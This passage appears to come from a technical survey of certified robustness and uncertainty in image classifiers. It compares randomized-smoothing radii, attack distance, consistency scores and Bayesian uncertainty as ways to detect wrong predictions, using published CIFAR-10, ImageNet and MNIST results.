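Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.90 gives an l2 radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a p_A of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

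The formula works because a change δ to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes A can lose. In the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share of votes for A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ||δ||/σ)

A's share of the votes stays above 1/2 as long as ||δ|| is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a change of size 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes.

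The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the base network. When the base classifier is linear and has two classes, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

### Radius against prediction score

Kumar and colleagues used two base classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They plotted each image's softmax score against its certified radius at σ = 0.25 and concluded that the two "correlate very little". Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores but small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores but large radii. They also compared images of these two kinds side by side and saw no pronounced visual difference.

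The paper gives no correlation coefficient, so its conclusion rests on how two scatter plots look. A plot with many points in the "wrong" corners could have a coefficient of zero or a modest positive one. The paper also describes the score only as the softmax prediction score for the picture. This could be the base classifier's score on the clean picture or an average over the noisy copies, and the two would need different explanations.

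The plots compare the radius only with a single network's confidence, so they don't justify Kumar and colleagues' interpretation that the radius neglects epistemic uncertainty.

### Votes and scores

Suppose the base classifier gives every noisy copy of a picture a score of 0.4 for class A and 0.3 for each of two rivals. All 100,000 votes go to A, so p_A is 0.99993 and the radius with σ = 0.25 is 0.95, the largest the procedure can return. The radius would be the same if every copy had given A a score of 0.99.

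The share of votes that go against the majority is an uncertainty estimate. The certified radius is an exact function of this estimate, so the two rank pictures in the same order, apart from ties. The average score is a different uncertainty estimate, and counting votes loses most of the information in it.

The two estimates still constrain each other. Write v for the true share of votes for A, s for the average score of A, and K for the number of classes. A copy that votes for A gives it a score of at least 1/K, and a copy that votes for another class gives A at most 1/2. Therefore

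v/K ≤ s ≤ (1 + v)/2

The right-hand side implies that an average score of 0.95 requires at least 90% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of at least 0.32 when σ = 0.25, ignoring sampling error. The left-hand side is much weaker, because a unanimous vote guarantees an average score of only 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand. Like the Lipschitz bound, these limits guarantee robustness only for confident predictions.

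This fits the ImageNet plot, where many pictures have low scores and large radii. It fits the CIFAR-10 plot less well, because a picture with a very high average score can't have a very small radius. The CIFAR-10 points make more sense if the scores come from the clean pictures, because a network can be confident about a clean picture and still change its answer on many of the noisy copies.

### A certificate for the confidence itself

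Kumar and colleagues propose a smoothed classifier that averages the softmax scores of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Their simplest certificate treats the average score s as if it were a vote share. After any change of size R, the average score for A is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ)

Class A remains the prediction as long as its average score under noise stays above 1/2, which gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(s), where s is the average score at the original input. This radius is an exact function of the average score, so confidence and certified radius would correlate perfectly, even with the same base network and the same pictures. A certified radius therefore tracks either votes or scores, depending on which the formula uses, so the missing correlation is weak evidence about the true distance to the boundary.

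The team's main certificate also uses the spread of the scores. Choose thresholds s_1 < … < s_n, set s_0 = 0, and let p_j be a lower bound on the share of copies that give A a score of at least s_j. Then the average score after a change of size R is at least

Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ)

Each step from one threshold to the next works like a separate vote. The same method applies to the margin between class A's score and the highest score among the other classes. A stays the predicted class as long as its average margin is positive.

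In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A leads by 0.1 on every copy. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the simple certificate guarantees a positive average lead within a radius of only 0.03. The certificate that uses the spread guarantees this within 0.29, because it takes into account that no copy had a lead below 0.1. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, it also certified many more pictures than the simple version on both data sets.

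A certified score of 0.9 means that no change to the input within the radius can push the average score below 0.9. Such predictions aren't necessarily right 90% of the time, because the method doesn't calibrate the base network.

### Could the certificate hide a correlation?

If the certified radius fell short of the input margin by a much larger factor for some images than for others, the relation between confidence and the margin would be stronger than it appears in Kumar and colleagues' plots.

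The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers on 200 pictures and needed changes at least 30 times the certified radius to succeed. But their attacks used only the predicted class, and randomness in the votes near the decision boundary hampers such attacks, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

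Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, give a reason the factor varies from picture to picture. Cohen and colleagues' formula has to hold for any base classifier, including one whose scores jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The scores of real networks change more gradually, so the true radius is larger than the formula gives, mainly for pictures with low vote shares.

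This correction seems too small to matter for Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.25, Delattre and colleagues estimate a local slope of 25. At that slope a score can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.04, which is nearly a jump at this noise level, and their formula enlarges the radius by only about 0.1% when the vote is nearly even. In their illustrative example, with a slope of 4 and noise of 0.12, the gain is about 18%. Most of a thirtyfold gap must have other causes, such as weak attacks and the shape of the boundary. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the change, but real boundaries curve differently around different pictures, which could well change how the pictures rank.

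The certifying procedure is also uneven in how it treats rival classes. It assumes that every vote not cast for A goes to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues' full formula uses the runner-up's share p_B:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If class A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.25, but the procedure abstains. Votes are more likely to be spread out like this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

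Sampling error has little effect on most pictures. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derive the approximate radius for n copies when the true vote share is v:

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(v − z·√(v(1 − v)/n))

For the usual 99.9% guarantee, z is 3.09. With v = 0.90 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.28 for 1,000 copies, 0.316 for 100,000, and 0.320 for an unlimited number. With 100,000 copies, the radius varies by only about 0.4% between repeated runs, too little to change the ranking of many pictures.

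The exception is at the top of the range, where even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can't certify more than about 3.8σ. Many ImageNet pictures reached this limit, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies per picture. Just below the limit, a few votes for other classes change the radius a lot. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that raising the vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ.

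Ties at the limit weaken a rank correlation, but if a share q of the pictures tie, Kendall's tau can still reach 1 − q², or 0.75 when half of them tie. Neither the limit nor sampling error would turn a strong correlation into almost none, but the uneven shortfall might. Comparing confidence with attack distance for the same smoothed classifier would be a direct test.

### The same pictures under different training seeds

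Certified robustness also depends on the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST with the same design and data but different seeds. They checked the networks on the first 100 test digits with the verifier α,β-CROWN rather than randomised smoothing. The verifier tries to prove that no l-infinity change up to a given size alters the prediction.

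| Size of change | Average share certified | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so a user could not have told from accuracy that one network was far easier to certify than another.

The distances probably vary much less than the shares. The average share drops by almost 60 points between 0.006 and 0.008, so many digits must have certified radii in that narrow band, and a small shift moves many of them across the threshold. At that rate, 28.9 points correspond to a shift of about 0.001, or 14% of 0.007. Some of the variation may also come from differences in training length, because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The verifier's limit of five minutes per digit may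 also contribute, since a digit that it failed to certify in that time could still be robust.

Le and Cao then split the digits into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. Results on the two halves correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that the seed mostly raises or lowers the margins of all digits together. Such a shift would leave the ranking of digits within each network unchanged, which fits Bosman and colleagues' comparison of MNIST networks.

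On a second data set, pictures of Mars's surface with or without frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points and the correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so it is very weak evidence that the ranking of the networks depends on the pictures.

Retraining with another seed can therefore move a picture from one side of ε to the other, even if accuracy and the order of the pictures stay the same. A threshold chosen to flag low-robustness inputs may not suit the retrained network. Le and Cao did not record confidence, so it is unknown whether the less robust networks were also less confident.

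### Predicting the vote in a single run

Computing a vote share with 100,000 runs of the network takes too much computation to be a practical way to flag inputs. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the vote share from the unaltered picture in one run. For each training picture, they ran noisy copies through the base classifier and recorded the share of votes for each class. They then retrained only the output stage of a copy of the base classifier, using the vote shares as targets instead of the correct label.

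The predicted share for the top class, q_A, may be too high, so the team corrects it with a fixed offset. On held-out pictures they compare each prediction with a lower bound on the actual vote share, and they choose an offset δ large enough to cover a set fraction of the differences. The radius for a new picture is

σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

With a predicted share of 0.97, an offset of 0.05 and σ = 0.25, this gives 0.35.

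On four data sets, the share of test pictures that were both correctly classified and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 noisy copies per picture. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.3% compared with 70.9%. Preparing the targets and retraining saves more work than it takes after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures. However, the main comparison set both methods to 75% confidence, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%. At 75%, the corrected share could be too high for as many as one picture in four.

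The predictor outputs an ordinary softmax confidence, but it is trained on votes instead of labels. Its success suggests that the base network's features for a clean picture already contain much of the information about how the network would classify noisy copies. Ngnawé and colleagues' pseudo-margin gave similar evidence about attack distance. But the main results compare totals, which can match even if individual pictures are ranked differently. On CIFAR-100, the predictor gave 24% of the pictures a corrected share between 0.5 and 0.75, just above the certification threshold, compared with 20% for the real votes.

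The offset is valid only for pictures from the same source as the held-out set, which excludes any picture an attacker has altered. An attacker could look for a change that makes the predicted vote share high even though the actual share among the noisy copies would be low.

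## Whether distance to the boundary reveals errors that confidence misses

If attack distance and confidence ranked inputs identically, they would be equally good at detecting wrong predictions, and combining them would gain nothing. In a perfectly margin-consistent network, the same would hold for attack distance and the logit margin. Error detection is therefore an indirect test of whether two scores rank inputs the same way. If their AUROCs for detecting errors differ, their rankings must differ too, but equal AUROCs are weak evidence that the rankings match, because two scores can make equally many mistakes about different pictures. The most informative test is whether, among pictures with equal confidence, those nearer the boundary are wrong more often.

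### Errors lie closer to the boundary

Qin and colleagues showed with their ten groups that accuracy rises with attack distance. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues compared how far correctly classified and misclassified pictures lay from the boundary throughout training. After each pass through the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST training set, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 random pictures. With and without adversarial training, misclassified pictures lay much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, and their distances varied less.

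The team's explanation is that the training loss penalises wrong predictions, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified pictures. Once the boundary has passed such a picture, the prediction is right, but the picture is still close to it. If so, any distance score will also flag some correct predictions that the network has only just learned.

Mickisch and colleagues suggest that distance could be a helpful uncertainty measure because the network usually gives high confidence to both correctly and incorrectly classified images. But confidence could still separate the two groups perfectly, for example if every wrong prediction had a confidence of 0.99 and every right one 0.9999. The researchers did not test how well confidence ranks errors, so their results don't show that distance adds information beyond confidence.

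### Pictures unusually close for their confidence

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) ran the cleanest test of whether distance to the boundary adds information beyond confidence, in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They looked for pictures closer to the boundary than others with the same confidence, and checked whether the network misclassifies these more often than its confidence implies.

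They trained one convolutional network on each of three two-class data sets and gave each network a different weakness. The cat-and-dog classifier's training data contained no black cats. The classifier of men's and women's faces was trained on colour photographs but tested on greyscale ones. To make the footwear classifier overfit, they trained it for 75 passes through the data, when 25 would have been enough. They then rescaled each network's logits on validation data so that any errors they found would not simply reflect poor calibration.

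The Boundary Attack measures distance using only the network's predicted class. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the network puts in another class, then moves step by step towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary. The size of the remaining change, averaged over the pixels, is the attack distance. A smooth curve fitted to all the pictures gives the expected distance at each level of confidence. The search picks the pictures whose distances fall furthest below the curve.

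Bennette and colleagues score a search by dividing the number of errors it finds by the number that confidence predicts:

ratio = (errors among the selected pictures) / Σ (1 − confidence)

Fifty pictures with an average confidence of 0.9 should include five errors, so if they include ten, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 2. Each search selected 50 pictures from a random set of 2,000 that the network had assigned to one class with confidence above 0.65, and the team repeated this 1,000 times.

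On the cat-and-dog pictures, the distance search reached an average ratio of 4 after 20 pictures and was still above 2 after 50. Random selection, selection by lowest confidence and two older search methods all stayed close to 1. On the greyscale faces, the other methods reached almost 2 because the network was overconfident overall. The distance search still had the highest ratio on all three data sets.

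This is good evidence that distance contains information that confidence lacks. With two classes, the second probability is 1 minus the first, so the gain could not have come from using the probabilities better. Two pictures with equal confidence also have equal logit margins here, so by the first-order formula, the margin is steeper around the pictures below the curve. Many of the errors on the cat-and-dog set were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which fits the missing black cats.

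The size of the effect is harder to generalise because the networks had planted weaknesses. The ratio also fell as the search went on, so most of the extra information concerned a few extreme pictures. If twenty pictures, or 1% of the set, had an average confidence of 0.9, a ratio of 4 would mean eight errors instead of the expected two. Six extra errors would hardly affect an AUROC over all 2,000 pictures.

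Selecting the least confident pictures found more errors in total than selecting by distance. But the pictures selected by distance contained more errors than randomly selected ones, even though the network was about equally confident on both.

### Combining distance with reliance on fine detail

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* that distance alone is an incomplete measure of vulnerability. They observed that CIFAR-10 pictures with similar attack distances can need very different numbers of attack steps. However, the number of steps measures how long an attack takes, and two pictures at the same distance are equally easy targets for an attacker limited only by the size of the change.

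Their second ingredient is how much a prediction depends on fine detail, which attacks often alter. They convert the picture into spatial frequencies and remove them band by band, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changes. A prediction counts as vulnerable if removing only the finest detail changes it. Since removing frequencies alters the picture, the size of the alteration that changes the class is another upper bound on the input margin.

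After rescaling both measures to run from 0 (vulnerable) to 1 (robust), the team combines them with a harmonic mean:

T = 2dF / (d + F)

Here d is the rescaled distance and F is the rescaled frequency score. A low value of either lowers T. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 give a T of 0.32, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then splits the pictures into a trusted group and a group for a person to check. The table gives the percentage of pictures in the group to be checked that the network had misclassified, using distances computed with DeepFool.

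| CIFAR-10 network | Distance | Frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 32.7 | 29.8 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 11.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 12.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 |

The combination had the highest precision in every row, and also when the team measured distance with PGD. But precision depends on how many pictures the clustering flags and how often the network is wrong. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the error rate. The larger adversarially trained networks in Sournac and colleagues' benchmark misclassified roughly 15% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the 23.5% precision that distance alone reached with PGD on the robust ResNet-18 may not be far above chance. Nayak and colleagues also write that their method flags nearly 77% of incorrect predictions, but that would be a recall, which can't be checked against a table of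 precisions.

The experiment shows that using two measures of fragility can be better than using one. But because it has no confidence baseline, it doesn't show whether either measure finds errors that low confidence would have missed.

### Attack distance as a replacement for confidence

Yan and Weng compared attack distance with confidence directly. Their method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), uses distance in place of confidence to decide which predictions to reject, and trains the network so that distance separates right from wrong predictions more clearly.

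Two methods estimate the l-infinity distance to the boundary. Both compute the gradient of the training loss once, using the predicted class as the label, and change each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The slower method doubles the size of the change until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to locate the crossing. This takes 25 runs of the network.

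The faster method needs only two runs. It compares the logits at the picture with those a short step along the direction, which gives an estimate of how fast the lead over each rival is shrinking. If the predicted class leads rival i by g_i and this lead shrinks at rate s_i, the estimated distance is

r = min g_i / s_i, over all rivals with s_i > 0

This is the first-order formula restricted to one direction, and it takes hardly longer than computing confidence: 825 pictures per second compared with 952.

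The training method starts from a problem with ordinary adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, adversarial training raised the median distance of correctly classified pictures from 0.00089 to 0.0033, but it also raised that of misclassified pictures from 0.00017 to 0.00049. The AUROC for errors stayed at about 0.83. RAT therefore treats the two groups differently. To the ordinary loss ℓ(x, y) it adds a second term:

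- for a correctly classified picture, the maximum of ℓ(x + δ, y) over all changes δ up to 0.001;
- for a misclassified picture, the minimum of ℓ(x + δ, y) over the same changes.

For correctly classified pictures, RAT uses adversarial training, which pushes the boundary away. For misclassified pictures, it makes a change that helps the network towards the right class. If the picture is only just on the wrong side of the boundary, this change corrects the prediction and the added penalty is small. If the picture is deep inside the wrong class, the penalty is still large. RAT therefore tolerates mistakes near the boundary, where a distance score can find them.

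Comparing the two scores on the same RAT network is the relevant test of the hypothesis. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered pictures and the false positive rate when 95% of errors are caught.

| Data set and network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, distance | False positives, confidence | False positives, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.937 | 0.959 | 34% | 14% |
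| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 20% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.894 | 0.893 | 36% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 45% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 47% | 53% |

Distance detects errors better than confidence on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100 and less well on ImageNet. The largest difference in false positive rate, 34% against 14%, is also the least certain. The Wide ResNet misclassifies 2.4% of its pictures, or about 190 of the 8,000 in each test, so the rate depends on the ten or so errors that are hardest to detect. For confidence, the rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

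The CIFAR-10 advantage doesn't depend on RAT. On an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.898 for confidence and 0.913 for ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly changes the input to sharpen confidence. On the RAT network, the more thorough attacks PGD and FAB scored 0.965 and 0.963, slightly better than the single-gradient method. An approximate distance therefore works nearly as well as a more accurate one. If the advantage over confidence came from errors in the attack, more accurate distances might have removed it, but they didn't.

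It is less clear how much RAT's special treatment of misclassified pictures contributes. With distance as the score, plain adversarial training at the same small budget reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the Wide ResNet, within the spread of RAT's 0.959. That result is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 experiment that motivated RAT, where adversarial training brought no improvement. RAT's training also includes Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Mixup alone raised the AUROC of confidence on the Wide ResNet from 0.898 to 0.934, but lowered it on ResNet-110, so Mixup can't explain the gains there.

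Yan and Weng also compared the scores using only predictions above a confidence threshold. As they raised the threshold, all the scores got worse at finding errors, but distance worsened the least. This agrees with Bennette and colleagues' finding that distance is most useful among confident predictions.

### When stability adds nothing to the logits

Kalita and Singh reached a mostly negative answer using six very mild, non-adversarial image changes, such as a two-degree rotation. They used the same changes for their no-flip certificate, which judges a picture by its logit margin alone. Their consistency score is the average of label stability (the share of changes that leave the predicted class unchanged) and 1 minus the average shift in confidence.

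Their theory starts from the inequality behind that certificate: a change of class requires m ≤ √2 · ||Δ||, where m is the logit margin and Δ the movement of the logits. The proof is short. Let z be the logits of the original picture and a its predicted class. If the predicted class changes, some rival b has caught up:

z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a

Before the change, a led b by at least m, so the lead can only have vanished if

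m ≤ z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|

For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² is at most 2(u² + v²), because the difference between the two sides is (u − v)². Applying this to |Δ_a| and |Δ_b| gives

m ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ √2 · ||Δ||

The constant in the inequality can't be smaller. With a logit margin of 2, the class changes if a's logit falls by 1 and b's rises by 1, so Δ has length √2 and both sides equal 2. A Δ long enough to satisfy the inequality doesn't always change the class, since the logits can move a long way without changing the order of the top two.

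The clean output already contains the margin. Stability tests can therefore add information only through the displacement Δ, and the redundancy condition states when they don't. Suppose that, among pictures with the same logits, the displacements are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. Label stability and the shift in confidence are both computed from the logits and the displacements, so they then contain no further information about correctness:

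P(correct | logits, stability, shift in confidence) = P(correct | logits)

No score that uses stability can then have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the logits alone. But confidence may not be that best score, and if it makes poor use of the logits, a consistency score could still beat it while the condition holds.

Kalita and Singh tested the condition approximately by sorting the pictures into ten groups by logit margin and measuring whether larger displacements went with errors within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The six changes move the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and the margin largely determines which predictions flip.

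The results of the comparison with confidence are in line with the condition. In the table, "frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights and get only a new last layer for each data set. The figures are AUROCs for detecting errors on unaltered images.

| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
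| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10 networks trained in full | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen designs with a new last layer | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and the logit margin changed the AUROC by 0.001. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, label stability distinguished errors from correct predictions no better than chance.

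Averaging the network's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of a picture did help, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the CIFAR-10 networks trained in full. Averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting changed labels discards most of the extra runs' output.

The logit margin was also a strict but accurate filter. With a tolerance of 5%, the no-flip certificate passed 23% of pictures. Only about one in a thousand of those changed class under any of the six changes, far fewer than the guarantee allows. The network classified 98.9% of the certified pictures correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

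### Where confidence points the wrong way

The redundancy condition should fail when something distorts the logits themselves. Kalita and Singh therefore predicted that consistency would detect attacked pictures better than confidence would, then tested this with PGD attacks on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked pictures from unaltered ones.

| Largest change per pixel | Confidence | Consistency score |
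|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks pairs of pictures in the wrong order more often than not. At 2/255, in a random pair of one attacked and one unaltered picture, the attacked one has the lower confidence only 37% of the time. At 8/255 this falls to about 2%, because PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to push the picture deep into the wrong class.

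Reversing the rule to flag the most confident pictures would turn 0.02 into 0.98. But this detector would work only against attacks that produce high confidence. It would miss an attack that stops at the boundary, where confidence is low, and it would flag the network's most reliable predictions on ordinary pictures.

Consistency works here because blur and compression partly undo the attack, as they do random noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score detected errors better than the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11, and a score from blur alone reached 0.88, against 0.75 for the margin. The gain on noise disappeared when the team trained a model on other kinds of corruption to combine consistency with confidence.

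An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it, but fewer attacks then change the prediction. Kalita and Singh ran a version of PGD that rewards stability under the six changes. With a heavy weight on stability, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4/255, but only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction, down from 98%. With a lighter weight, 70% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67. A stronger attack might find a better trade-off.

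### Worst-case distance and mild changes measure different things

RAT's distance score beat confidence on CIFAR-10, while the consistency score did worse than confidence. These results are compatible even though both scores measure how easily a prediction changes, because a mild change to the input reveals little about its distance to the boundary.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the logit margin is roughly linear near the picture, a random change typically shifts the margin about 1/55 as much as the most damaging change of the same l2 size, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Size is no better a guide to the effect of the six changes, although they aren't random directions. On CIFAR-10, extra brightness altered the frozen networks' inputs about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it changed 2.8% of predictions, compared with 21.7% for compression.

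So among predictions with the same logit margin, the displacement under mild changes can be independent of correctness even though the steepness of the margin is not. Label stability is also coarse, because with six changes it has only seven possible values, and most confident predictions share the highest one. Attack distance varies continuously, so it can still rank those predictions.

The evidence that steepness helps is limited. RAT's distance did worse than confidence on ImageNet, and Bennette and colleagues found the clearest gains on networks with planted weaknesses. A direct test would repeat Kalita and Singh's comparison within groups of inputs with equal logit margins, using attack distance instead of displacement. If wrong predictions in those groups were closer to the boundary than correct ones, on ordinary networks with many classes, distance would provide information about errors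 that the margin doesn't.

Some errors cannot be detected by any measure of stability. Kalita and Singh kept only 2% of the training pictures for two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network then recognised only 9% of test pictures from those classes, but its predictions for them stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. It had learned to put such pictures firmly in other classes. Retinal scans showed the same pattern, partly because some diseases were rare in the training data.

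### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) score a prediction's robustness to errors in the classifier's learned probabilities rather than to changes in the input. They argue that nobody can know how much the learned distribution differs from the one that will produce future cases, but that one can calculate how large the difference could be without changing a given prediction.

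The method applies to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability p(c, f) of a class c and a list of features f. For given features, the classifier predicts the class with the highest joint probability. The method perturbs the model by replacing p with a mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some q makes another class at least as probable.

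The most damaging q puts all its weight on the runner-up class together with exactly these features. Let D be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up in joint probability. The two classes tie when (1 − ε)D = ε, which gives

ε = D / (1 + D)

This measure ranks cases by D alone, which is the gap between the top two class probabilities multiplied by p(f), the probability of the features. Suppose two patients both get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two diagnoses. If the first patient's features have a probability of 0.01 and the second's have a probability of 0.0001, their robustness values are about 0.008 and 0.00008. Both predictions have the same confidence, but the second patient is a much rarer kind of case, and less data supports the model's prediction.

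A second measure separately perturbs the model's components, such as the probability of each feature within each class, and has no such formula. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) gives a general way to compute such measures by searching for the smallest perturbation at which a steadily falling function reaches zero.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared both measures with six uncertainty estimates on 14 tabular data sets of medical, financial and other records. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones over all rejection rates. The component-wise measure was best on 6 of the 14 data sets with naive Bayes classifiers and on 7 with generative forests, which are related to random forests. When they trained naive Bayes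 on only 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, it was best on 9. This supports the argument that tolerance of error is most useful when the learned probabilities are least trustworthy.

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty provides most of the improvement over confidence that robustness does. On one set of student records, confidence from a generative forest scored 0.798, disagreement among ten retrained forests scored 0.939, and the component-wise robustness measure scored 0.946.

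According to the 2026 paper, robustness and uncertainty are complementary, and a weighted average of the two rankings is often better than either. Its results are more mixed than that suggests. Combining the component-wise measure with uncertainty was strictly better than either ranking alone on only 4 of the 14 data sets with naive Bayes and 2 with generative forests. On many of the others, the procedure for choosing the weights selected just one of the two rankings. In an earlier comparison by Detavernier and De Bock, which used only naive Bayes, neither robustness nor uncertainty was clearly better, and the combination was usually best or a close second.

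The measure based on D was usually worse than uncertainty when used alone, but it did better when the two were combined. With naive Bayes, adding it to the uncertainty ranking beat either measure alone on 8 data sets. That makes sense if it mainly contributes p(f), the rarity of the case, which the class probabilities omit.

Neural networks usually estimate class probabilities directly, so they have no joint distribution to perturb. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) proposes a robustness measure for such models and uses it to choose between classifiers. Detavernier and De Bock call image classification a promising next application, because image classifiers are often used on data that differ from their training set.

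## Bayesian, dropout and evidential uncertainty on inputs changed by an attack

Bayesian and dropout networks also vary the model instead of the input, by drawing many sets of weights. Most studies that relate the disagreement between these draws to attacks measure it on the adversarial example, whereas the hypothesis concerns the unaltered picture. The same network can do well on unaltered pictures and badly on attacked ones.

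The linear classifier with two classes is an example. Its confidence ranks unaltered inputs exactly by input margin. Suppose its logit margin falls by g for each unit of distance, and an attacker moves every input by ε straight towards the boundary. An input with logit margin m has an input margin of d = m/g. If ε is larger than d, the input ends in the wrong class with a logit margin of

m′ = gε − m

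Suppose g is 40 and ε is 0.2. An input with a logit margin m of 2 has an input margin of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.88. The attack changes its logit margin to 6 and raises its confidence to 0.998. A second input with m = 6 has an input margin of 0.15, and the attack lowers its confidence from 0.998 to 0.88. The attack therefore swaps the two confidences, so the more fragile input now has the lower uncertainty, even though confidence on the originals ranked the inputs' robustness correctly. An uncertainty measure's failure to detect attacks is thus no evidence against the hypothesis, and its success is little evidence for it.

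### Stopping at the boundary and passing it

An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops at the boundary, where confidence is at most 0.5 and entropy at least 0.69, whether the original was 0.01 or 1 away. With a longer change, the outcome depends on how far past the boundary it goes. In the linear case, uncertainty is higher after the attack than before only if m′ is less than m, which means

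ε < 2d

So an attack raises an input's uncertainty if the input's margin is more than half the length of the change, and lowers it otherwise.

This arithmetic doesn't strictly bind epistemic estimates. At the boundary, every draw of the weights could give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the mutual information would be zero. But suppose the draws disagree slightly, so that their logit margins have a small standard deviation s. With two classes and an average probability p, the mutual information is then about

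I ≈ p(1 − p)s²/2

The factor p(1 − p) is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Mutual information and the variance of the probabilities therefore both peak at the decision boundary, even if the draws disagree about the logits by the same amount everywhere. A rise in either measure there doesn't show that the model has detected anything unusual about the picture.

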